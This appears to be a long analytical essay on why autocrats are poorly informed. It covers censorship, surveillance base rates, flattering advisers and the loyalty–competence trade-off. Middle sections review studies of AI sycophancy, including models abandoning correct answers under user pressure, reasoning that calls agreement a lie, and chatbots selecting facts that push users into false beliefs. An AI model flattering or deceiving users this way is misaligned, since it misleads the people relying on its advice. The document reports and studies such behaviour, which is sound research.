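Chinese censors also leave some criticism alone. Studies that Talgatova reviews found that the censors concentrate on posts that could help people organise, and tolerate complaints about government performance more readily than challenges to the party's right to rule. The leadership therefore gets some information about bad roads and corrupt clerks, but less about how many people would like a different government.

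*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) found that a statistician could, in principle, correct for censorship if the rates of distortion are known. If censors delete 80 percent of critical posts, for example, multiplying the number that remain by five gives the original number. But the rate in China keeps changing, because the government's aims shift, officials issue new directives daily and private companies carry them out. If the rate could be anywhere from 60 to 90 percent, 100 remaining posts could represent anywhere from 250 to 1,000 originals. A ruler could learn the deletion rate by ordering companies to keep records, but those records would not include the posts that people decided not to write.

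According to Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, AI makes a first pass through the material and human censors judge the ambiguous cases. Law has an interest in finding weaknesses in the system, but he acknowledges how much it can do. It is unclear whether AI has saved money. One Taiwanese estimate put China's spending on "stability maintenance" at 1,331.7 billion yuan in 2019, more than its official military budget.

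### Ten real threats in a million people

Rulers may care less about average opinion than about the few people who could organise a revolt. These people are hard to identify even with a very accurate system, because there are so few of them. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and correctly classifies 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else. It would flag about ten real threats, along with 1 percent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only about one in a thousand of the people flagged would be a real threat.

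The same system performs very differently if what it looks for is more common:

| Real cases per million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

Accuracy can be a misleading measure here. A system that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.999 percent of the population in the first row but would find none of the ten real cases. The useful measures are how many real cases the system misses and how many innocent people it flags.

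Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice between these errors the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and argue that no amount of computing power can remove it. If the state lowers its threshold for flagging people, it catches more opponents but also harasses more innocent people, some of whom may become opponents as a result. Raising the threshold reduces this harassment but lets more real opponents go undetected.

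That goes too far, since a better system can improve the numbers. Suppose the police run a second test on everyone flagged, just as accurate as the first and with unrelated errors. About 100 innocent people would remain, along with nearly all of the ten. But such a test is hard to find. Two AI systems trained on the same police records will tend to suspect the same innocent people. A brutal regime may be willing to question 10,000 people to find ten, so the false flags matter only if they overload the police or cause enough anger.

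Anastasopoulos and Lian cite the end of China's zero-covid policy as an example of the dilemma. Protests against the policy broke out in November 2022, and the government abruptly loosened restrictions on 7 December. But health codes enforced rules about infection and movement, and did not predict who would rebel. Much of the anger was about the lockdowns themselves. The episode shows that automated control can provoke resistance, but it is only indirect evidence about predicting dissent.

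### Data that officials cannot easily falsify

A defender of Harari's argument could reply that much of the data about a modern economy comes from people with no reason to lie to the ruler. A shopkeeper who accepts a payment by phone wants the right amount, and a power company wants accurate meters. Satellites can measure crops without relying on a governor's report. AI makes these sources more useful because it can compare millions of records with what officials claim. A separate problem is that some knowledge never reaches the capital, even though nobody falsifies it.

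This reply works best against inflated reports. If AI and satellite images had existed in 1958, a ruler who wanted the truth could have used them to check the reported harvests, and would have had a much better chance of finding it. An AI system could also compare complaints posted online with the summaries that reach the capital, which is in effect what Pan and Chen did. A person flagged by the system is also more likely to be guilty here than in the search for rebels. If one official in ten inflates his figures, as in the last row of the table, most of the officials flagged would be guilty.

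But data can lose this advantage once officials' careers depend on the results. Anastasopoulos and Lian invoke Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a ruler promoted governors according to how bright their cities were at night, some would leave the street lights on to improve their results. Faking several independent measurements at once is harder than faking one. A ruler who used several and changed them without warning would probably stay ahead of the manipulation for some time, though he would still have to trust whoever ran the checks.

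Punishing officials for false reports can also undo some of the benefit of audits. In Putkaradze's model, lies accumulate because nobody dares to retract one. If an audit leads straight to prison, officials have even more reason to defend their old figures. An amnesty for those who correct them would let the distortion shrink, but a feared ruler may have trouble making such an offer believable, for the same reason that officials don't believe his promise to welcome bad news.

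### Models trained abroad

Today's language models were trained on far more uncensored text than the systems in Yang's experiment. A ruler could use a foreign model, or a domestic one trained partly on foreign text, to recognise criticism that his citizens avoid voicing. But Yang and Roberts (2023) point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censorship and propaganda in autocracies also shape the text that companies in democracies use to train their models.

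*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) gave an early sign that censorship can affect what AI learns. Yang and Roberts trained one set of word embeddings on Baidu Baike, a Chinese-language encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, and another on the Chinese Wikipedia, which is uncensored and which China regularly blocks. Word embeddings represent the meaning of a word as numbers, based on the words around it. The two sets linked concepts such as democracy and collective action with very different adjectives.

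More recent research found a similar influence on American chatbots. Fortune (2026) reports an audit that put 6,051 prompts about 37 countries to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. The models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably when asked in the country's main language than when asked in English. Some of these models are now old, but Waight and Yang, two of the researchers, say that they repeated the study several times before publication and that the findings held.

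A ruler who asks a foreign model about his country in his own language may therefore get back some of his own propaganda. Asking in English should reduce this bias but may not remove others. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that widely used models from five companies were significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict free expression.

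Even if a model's answers were perfectly candid, they could draw only on its training data and other inputs. Its explanation of why people in a poor province tend to resent a new tax might be valuable to a ruler whose staff are afraid to raise the subject. But he could not learn from the model whether people in that province resent the tax this month unless someone there had told the truth.

### Better information and false precision

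AI is most useful to a ruler when somebody can check its answers. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that it can identify a known person in a controlled setting, filter text with predictable features and help human analysts decide what to read first. The state already has a photograph or a list of banned phrases to check the results against, or a person to review them. Harvest measurements and payment traces can also be checked.

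There is also evidence that surveillance AI reduces protest. In his talk *AI-tocracy*, the Harvard economist David Yang (not the author of the Weibo experiment) reports on data about China's facial recognition companies and their government contracts. Local unrest led police to buy more of the technology, and greater investment in it suppressed later unrest. This counts against the view that AI is no help to autocrats. But fewer protests do not necessarily mean fewer angry people, and rulers who suppress protest lose one way of finding out how angry people are.

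False precision arises when a system measures very exactly something other than what the ruler wants to know. Suppose half of a country supports its leader, but fear leads another 20 percent to say they do. A poll of 1,000 people would show support of about 70 percent, give or take 3 points. An AI system that analysed statements from 10 million people would also estimate 70 percent, with a margin of about 0.03 points. The extra data would make the random error a hundred times smaller but would not reduce the 20-point error caused by fear.

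A ruler who knows he is poorly informed may try an unpopular policy in one province first, or make sure he can reverse it. A ruler who believes the 70 percent figure has less reason to do either. If he then imposes the policy on the whole country at once, the AI system will have raised the risk of an uprising even though he is no worse informed than before.

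## Advisers who agree with the ruler

A ruler who receives accurate figures can still misjudge them if the people he discusses them with want to please him. For example, a finance minister may present accounts that would pass an audit and then praise a plan that those accounts show to be unaffordable.

Sycophancy means agreeing with someone or praising them to win their favour, instead of advising them honestly. Unlike an official who overstates a harvest, a flatterer can change how the ruler interprets the facts without falsifying them. He can do this by endorsing the ruler's opinions and by choosing which true facts to mention.

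### How true statements mislead

Suppose a ruler is undecided about building a dam and puts the odds that it will work at even. His staff have ten true findings, five in favour and five against, and each one shifts the odds by a factor of two. If he hears all ten, the odds stay even:

1 × 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1.

An adviser who knows that the ruler likes the dam might present only the five favourable findings. A ruler who takes these for a fair sample will then raise the odds that the dam will work to 2⁵, or 32 to 1, which is a probability of about 97 percent.

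A ruler who knew how his adviser chose which findings to present would be more careful. If he was shown five favourable findings, and knew that there were ten in total and that the adviser always presented every favourable one, he could work out that the other five were unfavourable and return to even odds. If the adviser always presented the best five of ten, five favourable findings would justify odds of only about 4 to 1 that the plan is good. These odds assume that findings are independent and that each has a two in three chance of being favourable if the plan is good and a one in three chance if it is bad. But a ruler rarely knows how many findings his staff have left out.

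### Why advisers report what the ruler already thinks

Flattery can result from the way a superior judges his staff. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) uses a model of a firm to show that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when he evaluates them subjectively. A supervisor who cannot measure effort directly may compare a worker's report with his own impression. If the two differ, he may conclude that the worker was careless, so the worker is safer reporting what he guesses the supervisor thinks.

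Suppose an adviser has calculated that a war will cost 100 billion, but has heard that the ruler expects 40 billion. If the ruler rewards estimates close to his own, the adviser will report his best guess of the ruler's figure. He might give the rumour a weight of three quarters and his own calculation a quarter, and report 55 billion. The better he knows the ruler's mind, the closer his report comes to 40 billion and the less the ruler learns from it. An adviser who had no idea what the ruler thought would do best to report 100 billion.

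In this theory, the pressure to conform comes from the supervisor's need to make people work hard, so it can arise even if he is not vain. Prendergast finds that a firm may do better without incentive pay, since workers with less to gain from pleasing the supervisor have less reason to be dishonest. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) similarly argue that firms worried about favouritism will make pay depend less on performance and allocate rewards by bureaucratic rules. Monitoring supervisors' decisions directly is a poor alternative, partly because it creates yes men.

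The ruler of a centralised regime would find these remedies hard to copy. An adviser's post, fortune and sometimes life depend on the ruler's opinion of him. Fixed terms of office or promotion by seniority would protect honest advisers, but only if they bound the ruler, who would then have less power. Prendergast also finds that conformity is likely to make decision-making more centralised. He did not design the theory to explain governments, but if this finding holds for states as well as firms, flattery and centralisation may reinforce each other.

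Even advisers who don't fear the ruler may slant their advice. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) model an adviser who wants what his superior wants, except that he ignores what she would gain by rejecting every project. He tends to recommend projects that look better to her, even when another would be better for them both. A loyal minister might recommend a bridge over a more useful drainage scheme because he expects that the ruler would find drainage dull and fund nothing.

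### How training on approval produces agreement

Model sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. A language model has no post to lose, but companies train it partly on human approval. In a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A separate program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters favour answers that agree with the questioner, the reward model will give such answers higher scores.

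Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe mathematically how training can amplify such a preference. In an idealised version of the process, the chance of an answer after training is proportional to

(its chance before training) × *e*^(*βr*),

where *r* is the reward for the answer and *β* measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose that every answer endorsing a user's false claim earns one point more than every answer correcting it. Training then multiplies the odds of endorsement by *e*^*β*. A model that endorsed false claims 20 percent of the time would do so 40 percent of the time at *β* = 1 and 65 percent at *β* = 2. In the usual statistical model of such comparisons, a gap of one point means that raters prefer the agreeable answer about 73 percent of the time, so a moderate bias among raters can have a large effect on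 the model.

The effect of training on approval depends on the question. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch made agreement more common on those questions and correction more common on the rest. Training on approval can therefore make a model more truthful if raters recognise and prefer the truth.

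### How easily current models give way

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how long models hold a correct position when a user keeps rejecting it. A second AI model played the user, replying to each answer with a new argument for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 questions contained false factual premises, and another set of 100 assumed stereotypes. The table shows how often each commercial model ended up asserting the false premise or the stereotype as true.

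| Model | False premise, within 5 turns | False premise, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

For each model, the false-premise figures include two to eight questions on which even its first answer did not state the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its score, although a human who checked 100 verdicts agreed with 88.

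Some of these models produce written reasoning before they answer. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the correct explanation at first but agreed with the user at turn 12, although its reasoning described agreeing as a lie. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the cases they analysed in which the model gave in. A ruler who argues with a model until it agrees may therefore wrongly conclude that its assessment has changed.

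However, a user's objection may lead a model to find its own mistake, so a change of answer is not always flattery. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven frontier models and compared each with an exchange that was identical except that the user did not push back. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated under pressure and corrected itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without visible calculation, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

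A single sycophancy score also doesn't show how a model responds to different kinds of pressure. On everyday moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the comparison exchange when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly challenged it without giving an opinion. The mild challenge had the larger effect on Haiku 4.5. Neither kind of pressure had much effect on Claude Opus 5 in this test.

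An opposing opinion shifted a model's answers about 40 points more on close calls, where its answers were already divided, than on questions it always answered the same way. This matters for advice to a ruler because staff can usually settle the easy questions, and the decisions that reach him tend to be close ones.

Newer models are not always less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. The increase was statistically clear but small in practice. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic reports some improvement in its own recent models. The company's own automated audit scored Claude Opus 5 at 1.77 and Opus 5.5 at 1.60 for sycophancy, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

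### What flattery does to the user

A flattering answer does little harm if the recipient discounts it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people discount such answers in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first found that eleven AI models, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51 percent of personal disputes in which an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

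Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a version that disapproved of what they had done. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute.

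Participants also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more, and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, some participants read that the advice came from AI and others that it came from a person. Those who thought it came from AI trusted it less, but it influenced their judgement just as much. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected, so a ruler who regards his AI adviser as a neutral machine may be especially susceptible to its flattery.

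These experiments dealt with personal quarrels and compared flattery with disapproval, but did not include a neutral answer. No participant was a head of government deciding on policy. A ruler has other advisers and more experience of flatterers, which might protect him, but he may also be more used to hearing that he is right.

### A chatbot that flatters without lying

In the dam example, the adviser selected the facts once. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a chatbot keeps selecting facts to fit the user's opinion over a long conversation. The imaginary user in the study starts out undecided between two possible answers to a question and updates her beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability.

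In each round she voices an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever best supports the opinion she has just voiced. She assumes every report is impartial. Each piece of evidence has a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth, so every report shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5.

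Suppose the chatbot always flatters but reports only true evidence. When the user voices the true answer, the chatbot gives her misleading evidence only if both pieces are misleading, which happens 16 percent of the time. When she voices the false answer, one misleading piece is enough, and there is at least one 64 percent of the time. If *q* is her confidence in the false answer, the chance that the next report misleads her is

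0.64*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*).

This exceeds one half once *q* is above about 71 percent. A run of bad luck can take her past that point, after which the conversation tends to push her further towards the false answer, even though every statement in it is true.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false answer. This happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that always flattered and could invent evidence. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made it less common. But even when the chatbot flattered in only one round in ten, users became this sure of the false answer significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

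Warning users that the chatbot might flatter them also reduced the danger, but did not remove it. For warned users, a chatbot that flattered by selecting true facts was more dangerous than one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect. A ruler whose staff checked every fact in an AI briefing would catch inventions but could easily miss omissions.

The simulated user has no other source of information, which makes her more vulnerable than a ruler with several independent advisers. She also reveals her opinion in every round, and the chatbot could not tailor its selection to her otherwise.

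### Testing a model for flattery

A model's flattery comes from its training, and staff can test for it by asking the same question in hundreds of separate sessions, stating the ruler's view in some, reversing it in others and leaving it out of the rest. A minister who flatters out of fear or ambition is harder to test because he remembers what the ruler said last week and will adapt to any test he notices.

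The simplest tests to start with use questions that have known answers. If a model answers 90 percent correctly when given no opinion, but 60 percent when told that the president believes the wrong answer, his opinion has lowered its accuracy by 30 percentage points. Staff can also test questions that have no agreed answer. If a model recommends a tariff when the president is said to favour it and opposes the same tariff when he is said to dislike it, he learns nothing new from its advice on tariffs.

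Such tests need to include close calls and long arguments, since results from Huang and Zhang and from Tang and colleagues suggest that short tests on easy questions understate the problem. Even if a model passes, it is safer to consult it without revealing the ruler's opinion, for example by having a clerk word the question neutrally. This is difficult when the ruler's views are well known. A clerk who asks why foreign critics keep lying about the dam, for instance, reveals which answer would be welcome.

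People around the ruler can also reintroduce flattery after the model has answered. Suppose one in ten of a model's answers favours the dam. An aide who asks it twenty times has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one favourable answer, and can show the ruler only that one.

The model can also end up tuned to please the ruler, perhaps without his intending it. If his office rates the model's answers to his own questions and engineers train it on those ratings, the model may learn to match his opinions as well as his standards. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who asks the questions also rates the answers, but they did not test this. Even without tuning, a ruler who tries two systems may keep the more flattering one because its advice seems better to him, as flattering advice did to participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues.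 If he has appointed weak advisers because they seemed safe, few of them will object.

### When censorship reaches the censor

State censorship can bias an AI advisor before the ruler uses it. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must complete a security assessment before they release a model to the public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They asked most of the models each question 100 times. They tested DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025 and the other seven in 2023.

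When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused less than 3 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, and a model's country of origin mattered more than the language of the question. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, came out before the rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation having raised refusal rates, but Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove it.

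Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but they may not notice when an answer is wrong or evasive. Pan and Xu classed about 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers as completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, were within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall filtering system and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law.

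An official who uses such a model to prepare a briefing may therefore repeat the government's own position to it as if it were independent analysis. This would be worst on subjects such as protests and dissidents, which the leadership probably already hears too little about. Foreign models are only a partial remedy, because Chinese state media have influenced their training data too. Fortune notes that this does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated them.

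Pan and Xu tested models that companies offer to outside users, and the Chinese government may use different ones internally. It could give senior officials an uncensored model, which would remove this bias. But such a system would probably record every question, and an official who feared the ruler might hesitate to ask it how many people had joined a protest.

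## Why rulers prefer loyal officials to able ones

Rulers have sometimes deliberately chosen weak advisers because they feared that able ones would betray them. A ruler faces this loyalty–competence trade-off when abler subordinates are also more dangerous.

Nepotism can produce equally poor appointments, but out of affection rather than fear. A ruler who gives the treasury to a cousin he is fond of would do so even if every able candidate were harmless. A ruler may also want the best candidate but misjudge who that is. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would happen if the ruler's hold on power became secure. A ruler who had avoided able people out of fear would start to appoint them, while the other two would carry on as before. Real appointments often have mixed motives, since a cousin whom any successor would dismiss or jail is also a fairly safe choice.

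### Why ability makes betrayal easier

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) that competent subordinates tend to notice a leader's weakness and change sides sooner. A leader who worries about losing power, and about what will happen to him afterwards, therefore gives more weight to loyalty. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes the paper as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies, and Sonin summarised it for general readers in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*. Sonin's historical example is Hitler, who replaced professional military leaders with old Nazi Party colleagues in the last months of the war. He calls the model a "toy", meant to show roughly how something works rather than to make precise forecasts.

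*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) extends the 2011 model from a single choice of adviser to a long series of power struggles. In each period the ruler is either safe or vulnerable, but does not know which. He appoints an adviser and can choose how accurate the adviser's judgement is. The adviser judges whether the ruler is in danger, learns what a rival would give him for his help, and then reports his judgement honestly or lies. If the adviser warns of danger, the ruler takes burdensome precautions. The ruler loses power only if he is vulnerable and has taken no precautions.

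An adviser who sees no danger has no reason to lie. One who does see danger can say that all is well and wait for the rival to reward him, but he faces punishment if the ruler survives. Let *q* be the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, *a* the adviser's accuracy, *w* his pay for loyalty, *π* the punishment for lying and *R* the rival's reward. He lies if

*R* > *w* + [(1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) / *qa*] × (*w* + *π*).

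Suppose *q* is 0.2 and the punishment is as bad as losing five years' pay. If an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time sees signs of danger, he can be 69 percent sure that the danger is real. He will lie for a reward of more than about 3.7 years' pay. An adviser who is right only 60 percent of the time can be just 27 percent sure, because most of his alarms are false. He would want more than 17 years' pay to lie.

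In this model, an adviser's ability is unrelated to his sympathy for the rival. An able adviser is more dangerous only because he can better judge when betrayal will succeed. If able people also tended to have closer ties to the opposition, the trade-off between loyalty and ability would be sharper.

### The risk from an able adviser and from a mediocre one

Some invented numbers show how a ruler might do better with a poor adviser. Suppose that he is vulnerable in one year out of five and falls if nobody reports the danger. If *b* is the chance that the adviser hides a danger he has noticed, the ruler's risk of falling in a given year is

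0.2 × [(1 − *a*) + *a* × *b*].

The first term in the brackets covers dangers the adviser misses, and the second covers those he sees and conceals.

| Adviser | Accuracy | Chance of hiding a danger | Yearly risk of falling | Share of years with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able, may betray | 0.9 | 0.4 | 9.2% | 16% |
| Mediocre, loyal | 0.6 | 0 | 8% | 44% |
| Fair, loyal | 0.7 | 0 | 6% | 38% |
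| Able, loyal | 0.9 | 0 | 2% | 26% |

The mediocre adviser is slightly safer for the ruler than the able one who may betray him, even though the mediocre adviser misses four dangers out of ten. The ruler would much prefer an able adviser who never betrayed him, but he cannot tell in advance which able advisers will stay loyal.

The last column shows a loss that the risk formula leaves out. Poor advisers raise many false alarms, which lead to needless precautions. If one round of precautions counts as a loss of 1 and losing power as a loss of 5, the ruler loses about 0.62 a year on average with the able adviser who may betray him and 0.68 with the loyal one of fair ability, so he should choose the able one. If losing power counts as a loss of 9, the figures become 0.98 and 0.92, and the loyal adviser is the better choice. Egorov and Sonin prove more generally that the more a ruler stands to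 lose, the less competent the adviser he appoints.

However, once the cost of precautions is included, the adviser with an accuracy of 0.6 is never the best option in this example. A ruler frightened enough to prefer him to the able one would do even better by taking precautions every year and consulting nobody. Egorov and Sonin restrict their results to cases in which an adviser is worth having, so their model explains why rulers choose moderately weak advisers better than it explains why some choose hopeless ones.

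### How repression leads to weaker advisers

How much a ruler would lose by being overthrown depends partly on how he has treated his opponents. In the 2026 model, the winner of each power struggle decides whether to kill or spare the loser. Killing him removes a rival who might return, and may bring a period with no challenger at all. But it also gives the winner a reputation for killing rivals. If he is later overthrown, the new ruler will expect him to kill again once back in power, and so will usually execute him.

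A ruler who has killed has little reason to stop, since he cannot undo his reputation. He now risks his life as well as his office, so he chooses a safer but less able adviser, which makes bad decisions more likely, including fatal ones. Egorov and Sonin call such a regime a "degenerate autocracy" because it becomes more repressive and governs worse at the same time.

In the model, a spiral of killing is always possible, because each winner kills if everybody expects losers to die. Under some conditions, winners can instead spare losers, who sometimes return to power, and rulers can risk appointing able advisers. Of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century, 17 held the office more than once, and Deng Xiaoping returned from disgrace to lead China. A country can also alternate between the two outcomes, and may leave the spiral when someone with a violent reputation dies of natural causes.

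This argument depends heavily on reputation, and Egorov and Sonin call their way of modelling it a shortcut. In the model, everyone knows whether a ruler has ever killed an opponent. Real rulers can blame a predecessor, kill in secret or go into exile with guarantees, all of which would weaken the link between repression and fear.

The historical cases also fit the model only loosely. Egorov and Sonin mention Nicholas II's entry into the First World War, the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falklands and Putin's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They accept that in each case the ruler's circle failed to warn him rather than betrayed him. The model can accommodate this, because a ruler who has picked weak advisers to guard against treason will still have them when he considers a war. But vanity, flattery or false reports could have produced the same failures. Egorov and Sonin also note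 that Putin has given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards, which could reflect fear of abler men or just friendship.

Picking examples from known disasters may also make the pattern look stronger than it is. Elected governments blunder too, and Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that the United States badly underestimated the cost of occupying Iraq in 2003. They cite broader research that found autocrats tend to pursue worse policies towards the end of their time in office. The model predicts this, although an ageing ruler might govern worse for other reasons.

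General Franco's Spain seems to be a counter-example. Nearly two decades after winning the civil war, Franco appointed technocrats whose reforms of 1957 to 1959 laid the basis for the Spanish "economic miracle". Egorov and Sonin reply that repression had already fallen sharply by then, so Franco had less to fear from able ministers. This is plausible, but if the model were strictly right, the regime's earlier executions should have given him a bad reputation for life.

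### When an official can expect a job under the next ruler

In Egorov and Sonin's model, an adviser betrays the ruler because a rival rewards him. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) instead considers what happens to officials after a ruler falls, when a subordinate who loses his post may find another under a later ruler. In Zakharov's model, less competent subordinates are more loyal and do more to keep the present ruler in power.

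A ruler who cares a lot about economic results therefore hires abler people and tends to lose power sooner, while one who cares more about the distant future hires incompetent people more often. Hiring incompetent people could then both keep a leader in power longer and make the country poor. If this is right, long-serving dictators should not have better economies than those who rule briefly, which Zakharov says is consistent with observation.

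### What appointments in China show

Researchers have tested the trade-off in China more than in most autocracies because Chinese officials leave detailed career records. The clearest case comes from Mao's last decade. In *Mao's last revolution*, Bai and Zhou (2019) used biographies of members of the Communist Party's Central Committee from 1945 to 1982. They found that during the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976), Mao's regime purged competent members and replaced them with mediocre ones. Able young members were more likely to lose their places than other members. Bai and Zhou suggest that the young had better prospects under Mao's successor and so put less effort into loyalty, much as Zakharov's model would predict.

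They also suggest that the purge came when it did because Mao gained less from competent subordinates once the new regime was secure. In Egorov and Sonin's model, by contrast, a ruler with less to fear appoints abler people. The two accounts are consistent if the regime was secure but Mao was worried about his own position, though career records can only partly show what he thought.

Later Chinese leaders seem to have avoided the trade-off. In *Political Selection in China*, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2014) studied provincial leaders who held office between 1993 and 2009. They counted a leader as connected if he had once worked in the same branch of the party or government at the same time as a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small body at the top of the party that decides on promotions. They measured performance by the province's economic growth.

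When a province's growth was one standard deviation higher, its leader's chance of promotion rose by 5.3 percentage points more if he was connected to the top leaders than if he was not, a big difference when the average chance was 7 percent. Connections did little for leaders whose provinces grew slowly. Jia and colleagues explain this by loyalty, arguing that the top leaders can safely promote an able man if his career ties him to them.

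Two further results support their explanation. The pattern was stronger when the provincial leader was much younger than his patron, and so more likely to be a follower than a competitor. It did not appear for ties to senior politicians who had no say in promotions. Jia and colleagues also found no sign that the pattern faded as a leader's record grew longer, which would be expected if patrons simply knew more about the provinces of people they talk to. However, the growth figures are official, and provincial officials have reasons to inflate them, so some of the "able" leaders may only have been better at reporting success.

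The trade-off may also be stronger near the top. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, argue that economic performance counts for more in promotions at the lower levels of Chinese government, where an able but disloyal official can do less damage. Similarly, Jost and Mattingly (2025), in *Networks of coercion*, found that strong ties to the military improved a civilian politician's chance of reaching the Central Committee but reduced his chance of joining the Standing Committee, particularly if he was outside the leader's own network. Although military ties are not the same as ability, both make a subordinate more useful and more dangerous to the leader.

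### Loyal generals and experienced ones

Rulers may accept the danger posed by able officials if they need competence badly enough. *How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly 2022) examines more than 10,000 appointments in the Chinese military. Around the protests and leadership splits of 1987 and 1989, and again around the fall of the politician Bo Xilai in 2012, the share of generals on the Central Committee with career ties to a top leader rose from 21 to 39 percent. When tension with the United States over Taiwan grew in the late 1990s, the share with combat experience began rising from 6 percent and eventually reached 23 percent.

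These results depend on a handful of episodes. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced the main findings from the same data. But when they defined periods of domestic threat differently, the effect of threat on factional appointments changed in size and even direction. The results for foreign threats were more stable in direction, though not in size. Mattingly has published a response. Officers who had fought in the 1979 border war with Vietnam would also have been reaching senior rank by the late 1990s, which may explain some of the rise in combat experience.

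Loyalty is also hard to measure from a career record. The Wilson Center's *The Decline of Factions in the PLA* reports that a career tie to a general on the Central Military Commission strongly predicted promotion under Hu Jintao but mattered far less under Xi Jinping. Xi may care less about factions, or he may have broken up networks loyal to other people, which would mean he cares a great deal about loyalty.

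McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that a strong army is not necessarily disloyal, since soldiers who overthrow a government must then face its enemies themselves. The studies together suggest that the trade-off between loyalty and ability is real but weaker than a ruler preoccupied with disloyalty would fear. Rulers can reduce it through personal ties, and foreign threats may force them to accept it.

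### Would an AI adviser end the trade-off?

None of these models and studies deals with AI, so applying them to it is conjecture. But if an AI system can judge danger as well as an able minister, and cannot gain a better post under a rival, a ruler can have able advice without the threat of betrayal. In the example above, his yearly risk of falling would drop to 2 percent.

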